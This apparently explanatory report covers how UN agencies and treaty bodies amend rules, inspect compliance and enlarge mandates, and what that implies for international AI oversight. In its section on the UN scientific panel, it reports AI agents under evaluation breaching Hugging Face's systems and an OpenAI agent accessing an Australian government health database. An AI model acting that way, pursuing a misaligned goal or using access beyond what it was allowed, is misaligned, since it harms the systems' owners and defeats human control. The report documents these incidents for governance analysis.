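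In April 2025 IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, S&P Global reported. That was four-fifths of the votes cast, well above the two-thirds needed for formal adoption. But another 24 states abstained, and the United States, which did not attend, campaigned against the plan over the summer.

The committee met again from 14 to 17 October to adopt the text. On the third day President Donald Trump announced that the United States would not comply "in any way, shape, or form", as S&P Global reported. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing tacit with explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. MARPOL lets the committee decide, when it adopts an annex change, that the change needs explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, representing half the world's tonnage.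 *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the draft contained fixed dates that assumed a sixteen-month wait before the rules took effect. With explicit acceptance the rules would probably have taken effect much later, if at all, and some of their deadlines might already have passed.

The committee never voted on that question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. China and India voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. Adoption required two-thirds of the votes, so the same 57 states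 could probably have defeated the text even if every abstaining state had supported it. The delay also held up three uncontroversial amendments bundled with the framework, including stricter pollution limits for ships in the Northeast Atlantic.

IMO (2025) announced that the session would resume in twelve months and that members would keep working towards consensus. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework came through a round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite American pressure. In November a working group ended without an agreed text. At the committee meeting that closed on 4 December, delegates did not reopen the adjourned session and so held no vote. They agreed only on a three-page outline for a new package, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More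 Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that a senior American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan.

The outline is weaker than the framework. It replaces two sets of emission limits with one that splits in two at an unspecified later date, and it would let companies meet their targets by investing in clean shipping projects that could earn them a return, according to *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026). Negotiations on the new text are due in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended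 the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the matter at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the verification that would follow.

Part of the dispute was about scope. Article 16 requires any amendment to an annex to relate to the substance of that annex and to be consistent with the convention's articles. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that several delegations argued in November that no scheme with compulsory payments belongs in Annex VI. IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that MARPOL could include such a scheme if its parties so decided. That advice seems sound for the pricing itself, which serves the annex's purpose as a means of cutting pollution from ships. A large fund that pays for projects on land is harder to justify on that basis.

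Tacit acceptance worked for decades because most amendments were minor and no state cared enough to oppose them. It removes the wait for ratification, but states must still adopt the rule first, and a government that expects to be bound unless it objects has more reason to resist adoption. Rules on frontier AI would be at least as contentious as a carbon price, and the United States would be the country most affected.

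### Aviation and health

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has the most permissive annex procedure of the three UN agencies. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, two-thirds of its Council, or 24 states, can adopt an annex for all 193 members. The annex takes effect unless a majority of members disapprove. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. Here too, opting out can put a state at a disadvantage, because other states need not recognize the certificates of its aircraft and crews if they fall below the minimum standards.

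In March 1974 the Council used the procedure to adopt Annex 17, on security, which applied from February 1975. It requires each state to have an authority responsible for aviation security and to keep weapons off aircraft. Hijackings had become common, and the Convention does not mention them, but its list of subjects for standards ends with "such other matters concerned with the safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation" as may appear appropriate. This open-ended clause allowed the Council to add a new subject by annex, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not do.

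Writing standards did not ensure that governments followed them. In the 1990s the United States began assessing other countries' aviation authorities and restricting airlines from countries whose authorities failed. ICAO then introduced voluntary assessments, and in 1998 its Assembly made safety audits regular and mandatory from January 1999. Security audits began in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The Convention does not mention safety audits or security audits.

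ICAO signs a memorandum with each government before its auditors arrive. The auditors check whether the national authority has adequate laws, licensing procedures and trained inspectors, and they may visit airlines or airports to see how that authority works in practice. The authority remains responsible for inspecting the airlines. The alternative at the time was inspection by the United States, which probably made ICAO members more willing to accept this arrangement.

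The World Health Assembly can adopt binding regulations by simple majority on five subjects listed in the WHO constitution, including measures against the international spread of disease. The regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, no matter how many others reject them. One of the five subjects is standards for diagnostic procedures in international use, so the Assembly could arguably regulate AI systems that diagnose disease, though it has never tried to.

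On 1 June 2024 the Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, its main rules on disease outbreaks, by consensus. The amendments added a level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee to support implementation. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the amendments would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. The United States was already leaving the organization, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The amendments still became binding on other states, as the procedure intends. Outbreak rules that apply almost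 everywhere are useful even when one large country refuses them, but a frontier AI rule that the United States had rejected would miss most of the leading developers.

### AI rules in cars, ships and aircraft

Fast procedures already produce rules for AI in transport. These rules apply to the vehicle, whatever software controls it, and national authorities do almost all the checking.

| Field | Rule | Who checks, and what | International inspector |
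|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | A national approval authority and its testing laboratory check the vehicle type and the maker's safety documentation | None |
| Ships | IMO code for autonomous ships, voluntary at first | The state whose flag the ship flies, often through a private classification society | None on the ship; IMO audits the government |
| Aircraft | Existing airworthiness standards, with no annex on AI | A national or European regulator certifies the design | None for the aircraft; ICAO audits the regulator |

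A forum run by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe sets the rules for cars under a 1958 agreement. Four-fifths of the parties present and voting can adopt a regulation. It then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, and any party that objects is not bound. In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. The regulation applied only up to 60 kilometres an hour until a later amendment raised the limit to 130.

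A carmaker applies to one national authority, which has the system tested, examines how the company manages safety and approves the type. Other parties that apply the regulation must accept the approval. Germany's motor transport authority gave the first such approval to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021. No UN official tests the car, and the arrangement depends on national authorities trusting one another's work.

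The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement, but both belong to a parallel 1998 agreement, under which parties set global technical rules by consensus. A state that votes for a rule must start considering it at home but need not adopt it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates afterwards.

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic also had to change, because it requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment took effect in July 2022 after too few parties objected to block it. Under the amendment, an automated driving system can satisfy the requirement if it complies with national law on the vehicle and its use. Each country decides whether to allow driverless cars on its roads.

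IMO has moved more cautiously. In June 2025 its safety committee agreed on a timetable for regulating cargo ships that can sail by remote control or without a crew. A voluntary code was planned for May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience. Members would then adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, and it would enter into force in January 2032. The eighteen months between adoption and entry into force fit the usual pattern of tacit acceptance. Flag states would certify the ships, and port authorities could check them, as they do with conventional ships.

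Aviation has no separate annex for AI. An AI system in an aircraft or a control tower comes under the same standards as the equipment around it, and a national regulator decides whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Regulators struggle with this because their methods assume that engineers can trace each behaviour of a program to a written requirement, which engineers cannot do for a neural network.

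These arrangements would cover a general-purpose model only when someone installs it in a regulated machine. If a carmaker uses a chatbot's underlying model in its steering system, the authority approves the car but has no say over the same model elsewhere. The model's developer may never deal with the authority.

The audits in shipping and aviation could be a more useful example for AI than the technical rules. An international organization that checks whether each government supervises its own companies competently needs far fewer staff than one that inspects the companies, and it sees fewer commercial secrets. But a regulator can pass such an audit and still approve a dangerous product. American regulators, whose safety oversight ICAO had rated highly, approved software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed down the noses of two airliners before they crashed in 2018 and 2019.

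### Amendments that governments must ratify

Giving the IAEA responsibility for AI in general would mean amending its Statute. Two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference must approve the amendment after considering the Board's comments, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutional rules. The amendment then binds all members, including those that voted against it, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave the Agency.

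All the amendments that have taken effect so far, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, concerned seats on the Board of Governors. The most recent attempt would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. The General Conference approved it on 1 October 1999 and urged all members to accept it as soon as possible, but it was still pending nearly twenty-six years later, when the Director General reported on it in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Agency has about 180 members, so the amendment needs about 120 acceptances, and that number has risen as new members have joined.

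Unusually, the enlargement also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a regional group. In 2023 members officially recognized a list of 17 states that belonged to no group, The Astana Times reported in *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). Placing them is delicate because each region has a fixed number of seats, and some groups don't want to admit particular neighbours.

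Seats do not fully explain the delay. On the same day in 1999 the General Conference approved a second amendment, which would let the Agency adopt its budget every two years instead of annually. This change seems unthreatening, yet it too still lacked the acceptances it needed in July 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025). The main obstacle seems to be that few governments will take a treaty change to parliament unless something important depends on it.

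Other agencies have brought amendments into force, though slowly. IMO's founding convention has a similar two-thirds rule, and an amendment enlarging its Council was adopted in November 1993 and entered into force in November 2002, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members agreed within a year on an amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, but it entered into force only in October 1998, fourteen years later. ICAO's security annex had taken eleven months to come into effect.

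Under Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for the states that have accepted it. No state can veto the amendment at that stage, though a verification system adopted this way would not cover any government that preferred not to be inspected. The Additional Protocol has the same limitation.

### The autonomous weapons talks

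States can also add a protocol, a separate agreement attached to an existing treaty. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was designed for this. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. Since 2014 its members have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and many governments want a sixth protocol to restrict them.

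Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding text. By midweek the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That would have been more than enough to win a two-thirds vote at IMO or the OPCW, but the parties to this convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

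*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, but the account follows the successive drafts closely. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, meaning they had not agreed on it. On Friday the text offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite define. This became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

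At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The final decision, on 21 November, was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It leaves open whether that instrument will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording.

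Neither country would have had to join a protocol, because each state chooses which of the convention's protocols to accept. By blocking negotiations, they kept the other states from making a rule among themselves within this treaty. They may have feared that such a rule would become the standard by which everyone judged their weapons. The American campaign against the shipping framework is comparable, since MARPOL would also have allowed the United States to opt out.

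A protocol would not have provided inspectors either. The convention has only a small support staff in Geneva, so the negotiators would have had to create any verification system or borrow one from elsewhere. Checking whether a drone can attack without a human decision would be hard in any case, because a software update can add or remove that ability overnight.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. In 1996, after a review conference of the same convention tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately. They agreed on one within a year. That treaty now has about 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

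## Tasks given by the Security Council and the General Assembly

Like almost all treaty rules, the landmine ban binds only the states that joined it. The main exception is in Article 25 of the UN Charter, where UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A government can therefore owe a new duty the day after the Council votes, without signing anything. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it may impose sanctions and other measures short of force, or authorize force. Its orders under Chapter VII take priority over a state's other treaty duties, and the Charter's protection for domestic affairs does not block them.

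The Security Council can require a state to admit inspectors even if that state has signed no agreement, which no inspectorate's own organs can do. The IAEA's Board could demand entry to two North Korean sites in 1993 only because North Korea had signed a safeguards agreement. The Council's orders bind states but not organizations, so it can ask the IAEA to inspect but cannot order it to, although a 1957 agreement with the UN commits the Agency to help when the Council asks. A substantive Council decision also needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

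### Iraq after the Gulf War

Resolution 687, which the Council adopted on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to one with two abstentions, set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. The OPCW did not yet exist, so the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the non-nuclear inspections. It asked the IAEA's Director General to handle the nuclear ones, and he formed an Action Team separate from the ordinary safeguards staff.

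The resolution let the Special Commission designate sites itself, so inspectors could visit places that Iraq had not declared. That August the Council went further and demanded access to any areas, facilities, equipment and records the inspectors wanted to see. The Action Team seized documents and supervised the demolition of buildings at Al Atheer, where Iraq had been working on a weapon. By early 1994 it had shipped the last of the highly enriched uranium abroad. The IAEA had never done such work under a safeguards agreement.

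Iraq formally accepted the resolution after losing a war, and an oil embargo was to stay in place until it disarmed, but it still cooperated poorly. In September 1991 Iraqi guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with papers about the weapons programme. Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, four years after inspectors had gained the right to look anywhere. The UN withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Inspectors from the IAEA and a successor body, UNMOVIC, returned in November 2002, while the United States was preparing an invasion. The Council gave inspectors the right to enter, but they depended on sanctions and the threat of force to use it.

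That pressure was weaker in North Korea's case. In October 2006 the Council unanimously ordered it to give the IAEA wider access than its safeguards agreement required, but in April 2009 North Korea expelled the Agency's remaining inspectors.

### The joint team on Syria

On 7 August 2015, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which set up the joint OPCW–UN team on Syria. The resolution relied on a 2013 Council decision that already obliged Syria to cooperate, and did not invoke Chapter VII. It specified that cooperation meant access to every location, person and material the team considered relevant. The team could take up only attacks that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had already examined.

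Russia probably found this acceptable because the Islamic State group was also under suspicion and because the Council kept control of what followed. Early in 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over attacks that the team had attributed to Syrian forces. On 24 October, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate when the team was about to report on a sarin attack that had killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later, the team blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia vetoed two more draft renewals in November, the last of which would have extended the mandate by only thirty days. It complained that the investigators had never visited the town, which was true, and that their methods were unsound.

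The team was vulnerable because its mandate had an expiry date. The Special Commission's mandate had none, so ending it required a new decision, which the United States or Britain could veto. This kept inspections and sanctions on Iraq in place during the 1990s after other permanent members had lost patience with them. The Council later used the same device to make sanctions relief reversible under the Iran deal. The drafters of an AI mandate would have to decide whether a veto could end the mandate or extend it, and permanent members would care a great deal about that choice.

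### Resolution 1540 and the charge of legislating

Resolutions 687 and 2235 each dealt with one country. In resolution 1540, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004, the Council imposed permanent duties on every state. No state may support "non-State actors", meaning people or groups without a state's lawful authority, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, guard the relevant materials, and control its borders and exports. The Council also set up a committee to receive national reports, and its current mandate runs until November 2032. The committee has no right to inspect and visits a country only by invitation.

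Many governments objected that the Council was legislating. In the open debate before the vote, India and Pakistan, among others, argued that all states should take part in negotiating general rules, and that the Charter gives the Council the job of responding to particular crises. The objection has force, since fifteen governments, five of them permanent members, were requiring almost two hundred to change their criminal law. But the Charter's wording does not confine a "threat to the peace" to one country or one event, and the Council had done something similar in 2001, when it ordered all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. It has not made a regular practice of this, partly because the objections were so strong.

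Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour despite its complaint. The sponsors had made that easier by stating that the resolution did not alter the rights and duties of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW. China had insisted on removing a reference to intercepting ships. The five permanent members gave up little, because the resolution targeted terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own arsenals.

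### What the General Assembly can create

No member has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are mostly recommendations, except on matters such as the UN's budget. It can also set up bodies and give the Secretary-General tasks. In December 2016, with the Security Council deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that collects evidence for criminal trials. Russia said the Assembly had exceeded its powers.

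An older example that matters more for AI dates from 1982, when the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports that a state had used chemical or biological weapons in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Protocol bans their use in war but provides no inspectors. In 1987 the Assembly extended the request to cover reports from any member state. The resulting arrangement, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, has no permanent inspectorate and relies on lists of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. It remains the only standing international means of investigating an alleged biological attack.

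Findlay counts the UN missions that investigated chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war, between 1984 and 1988, among the temporary arrangements that fill gaps between treaties. The missions confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent, but Iraq went on using both. In 2013 Syria asked for an investigation, then argued for months over which incidents the team could examine. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, three days before a sarin attack on the suburb of Ghouta. Within days they collected samples there, which confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired it.

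| Mandate | Whom it binds | Access for those who check | What one veto can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 687, Iraq | Iraq | Any site they designate | Keep the inspections in being |
| Resolution 1540 | Every state | By invitation | Stop the committee's renewal, though the duties remain |
| Resolution 2235, Syria | Syria | Any relevant place, person or material | End the team at its expiry date |
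| Secretary-General's mechanism | Nobody | By invitation | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly founded two bodies without a vote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (in the last row) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel forty members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies and campaigners together for up to two days a year. The Assembly restricted both bodies to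 non-military AI and told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and voluntary donations.

The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's main worry about evidence, which is that by the time the science on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

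The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency there. The Dialogue's formal product was an eighteen-page summary by the two co-chairs, published on 8 September. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and is supposed to move towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

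In its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), the panel examined the July breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. It found that three conditions for losing control had appeared together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's view, stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. The brief came out about two months after the breach. The panel's findings need no UN approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

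Yet the panel could not have investigated the breach the way inspectors investigate a chemical attack. The Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research, so it has no mandate to run its own tests and no right to see OpenAI's logs, question its staff or examine an unreleased model. It may not prescribe policy, and there is no international commitment against which it could judge anyone's conduct. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies during a review in its session that starts in September 2027, when it could, for instance, let the panel receive incident reports.

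It could also copy the Secretary-General's mechanism and ask for an investigation whenever a member state reports a serious AI incident. After a chemical attack, much of the evidence is in the victim's country, which usually wants investigators to come. After an AI incident, important evidence may be in another country. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia could invite investigators to examine the database, but the records of how OpenAI had built and run the agent would be in the United States, which would have to consent separately.

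### Could the Council act on AI?

The Security Council probably has the legal power to act on AI. It has treated terrorism, weapons smuggling and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic as threats to the peace, and no court routinely reviews such findings. In principle, it could order a state to open a data centre to inspectors and set up the inspection body itself, as it did for Iraq in 1991. That body would not be bound by the limits of the IAEA Statute, but it would need specialists, most of whom work for the companies it would inspect.

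The Security Council has discussed AI since July 2023, when Britain convened its first formal meeting on the subject. The United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting focused on the safety of increasingly capable systems. France argued there that the Council was competent to address the subject because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

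Three permanent members gave little sign of wanting the Council to use that competence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council and might impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He wanted AI-enabled cyberattacks and military AI left to specialized forums that work by consensus. According to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), he also thought each state should decide for itself how humans control AI. China is more open and does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it may not accept inspectors sent by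 the Council.

The hardest laboratories to regulate through the Security Council would be those in the United States and China, because each country could veto an order against its own. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but no such rule applies to enforcement under Chapter VII. The two countries would also have reason to veto orders against close partners. The Council could act against a state that neither wished to protect, perhaps one that sheltered a developer evading other countries' rules. North Korea's example suggests that such a state might refuse to admit inspectors even after a unanimous order.

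Supporters of the Council route reply that resolution 1540 passed unanimously, despite the permanent members' veto power, because it targeted non-state actors. A successor could likewise target people who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Dario Amodei suggested something close to this at the September meeting, proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted evaluation and verification systems to check such commitments.

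A ban alone would probably pass but add little, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw any attempt by a non-state actor to make these weapons, whatever tools it uses. The resolution may also cover some models, because it requires controls on technology that is on a state's own control list and could help to design such weapons. A new resolution would matter mainly if it required governments to make AI developers test their models for dangerous knowledge, restrict access or report misuse. In 2004 the United States was asking other countries to adopt controls that it largely had already, whereas these duties would fall first on American and Chinese companies. A limit on publishing models would also hinder the open-source tools that Clément Delangue urged the Council to encourage.

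A duty to report lies between the two. Each state could decide for itself what safeguards against weapons misuse to require of AI developers, and report them to the 1540 committee or a similar one. The United States could accept that without admitting anyone to a laboratory, and it would suit Russia's preference for national control, though Russia would still object to the forum. The committee could compare the reports and publish the gaps, but it could not check whether companies had done what their governments reported.

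## Why states accept or resist an enlarged mandate

Nobody seriously doubted that the Security Council could lawfully order North Korea to admit inspectors in 2006, but North Korea still expelled the last of them in 2009. An organization's act is legal if the treaty, or a valid decision under it, permits the act, whereas political scientists call it legitimate if the governments subject to it recognise the organization's right to perform it. A government can think a decision wrong and still accept the organization's authority to make it, much as a losing party usually accepts a court's judgment.

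Legal authority and acceptance can exist without each other. Governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 as a stopgap until a proper trade organization came into being, which never happened because the US Congress would not approve it. The agreement's text created no organization, yet for 47 years its members met, kept a secretariat in Geneva and usually followed the rulings of its dispute panels. At the ILO, employers refused to accept the committees' reading of the right to strike, which halted part of the organization's supervision in 2012, although that reading turned out to be legally correct in 2026.

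### Research on how mandates grow

In *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, law professor Guzman (2012) compares the states that found an organization to the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel. An organization needs some independence to be useful, but it may then act against its founders' wishes. Guzman argues that governments have dealt with this risk mainly by keeping organizations weak, and have missed a good deal of useful cooperation as a result. Guzman bases this argument on states' incentives and the powers they have actually handed over, and does not measure how often organizations escape control.

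In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore studied the history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN refugee agency and the UN Secretariat, and found that mandates often grow without any plan to seize power. Staff define a problem in terms of their own expertise, find that their tools don't solve it, and conclude that they must deal with its causes. The IMF began by lending to countries short of foreign currency and ended up advising them on their domestic budgets, because bad budgets caused the shortages. The three case studies show how this happens, but they are too few to establish how common it is. The IAEA's path from counting declared uranium to judging a country's whole nuclear programme fits the pattern well.

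Governments that try to curb regional courts have had mixed success. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (2016), by Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer, compares three attempts. Gambia tried to take human rights cases away from the West African court, but the other members refused. Kenya wanted to abolish the East African court and got a restructuring instead. Zimbabwe persuaded its neighbours to suspend the southern African tribunal, which had ruled for white farmers over land seizures. The paper attributes the different outcomes to how hard secretariats, campaigners and regional parliaments fought for each court.

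Leaving altogether is rarer. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. States tended to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when an influential member had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main cause. Counting withdrawals misses milder forms of resistance, such as paying late or refusing a visit.

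### The state-level concept

For its first decades, the IAEA decided how often to inspect each plant based on the type of facility and the amount of material there. After the discoveries in Iraq, the secretariat began to evaluate each country as a whole. If it concluded that a state had declared everything, it inspected that state's less sensitive plants less often. Rockwood writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that a power reactor running on low-enriched uranium might get one visit a year instead of four.

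The secretariat later called this approach the state-level concept. Its staff identify the routes a country could take to obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate on the shortest and most sensitive ones. They can use any relevant information, including what other governments tell them. In 2010 the safeguards department said it would extend the approach to every state, though no treaty or safeguards agreement changed.

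In 2012 Russia attacked the concept, and other members shared some of its concerns. Russia's opposition surprised Rockwood, who had headed a section of the Agency's legal office, because Russia had backed the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, connects Russia's change of position to a July 2012 speech in which Vladimir Putin told Russia's ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats also knew that former staff of American government-linked laboratories had done much to shape the new safeguards.

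The objections are worth considering whatever the motive. Under the old system the rules were the same for every plant of a given type, which left little room for bias. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) argued that tailoring inspections to each country made them "prone to politicization", and that intelligence services might use the Agency to check their own leads. Critics also complained that the secretariat had gone ahead without the approval of the Board or the General Conference.

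A few states went further and argued that the Agency could not look for undeclared material at all in a country without an Additional Protocol. Rockwood has a strong reply. In 1970–71 the negotiators of the model agreement considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state reported. The Board also affirmed the wider duty several times between 1991 and 1993, before anyone had drafted a protocol.

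That answered the legal point but not the worry about who would judge each country and on what evidence. The General Conference asked for an explanation in September 2012, and the Director General's first attempt, eleven pages long, was poorly received. The Board merely took note of it in September 2013, and many states objected to mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution, according to Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013).

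The secretariat then invited written comments, held six technical meetings between January and July 2014, and in August published a much longer paper, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the IAEA promised that the concept would bring no additional rights or obligations and no new interpretation of existing ones. Counting nuclear material and checking it on site would remain the core of the work. The Agency also ruled out using the concept to get the access that only an Additional Protocol provides, and said that political considerations would play no part. In September the General Conference went further, adopting by consensus a resolution that required each state's agreement to the practical arrangements for inspections on its territory.

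A month later Berdennikov called the resolution "a serious improvement". Russia still wanted the secretariat to disclose the sources of outside information and defend that information before the Board, to bring unresolved suspicions about states without a protocol to the Board, and to publish a closed list of the factors it weighs. The clarifications therefore eased the dispute, largely because they dropped any claim that the mandate had grown.

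The dispute has stayed calm enough for the work to continue. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the Agency had applied a refined version of its state-level method to 45 states. Russian and American experts both helped to develop it, and in almost all those states the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell. But all 45 have an Additional Protocol, and the Agency had already concluded that each had declared all its nuclear material and activities. It was still adapting the method for states without a protocol, where the disagreement had been strongest. Russia has not accepted the approach in principle. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, its delegate, Mikhail Kondratenkov, called state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board receives a full report and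 decides (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

### Iran after the strikes

Iran's dispute with the IAEA concerns duties Iran accepted in 1974. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors stopped work for their own safety, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, which parliament had passed with the votes of 221 of the 223 members present, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. The IAEA replied that a state may not suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

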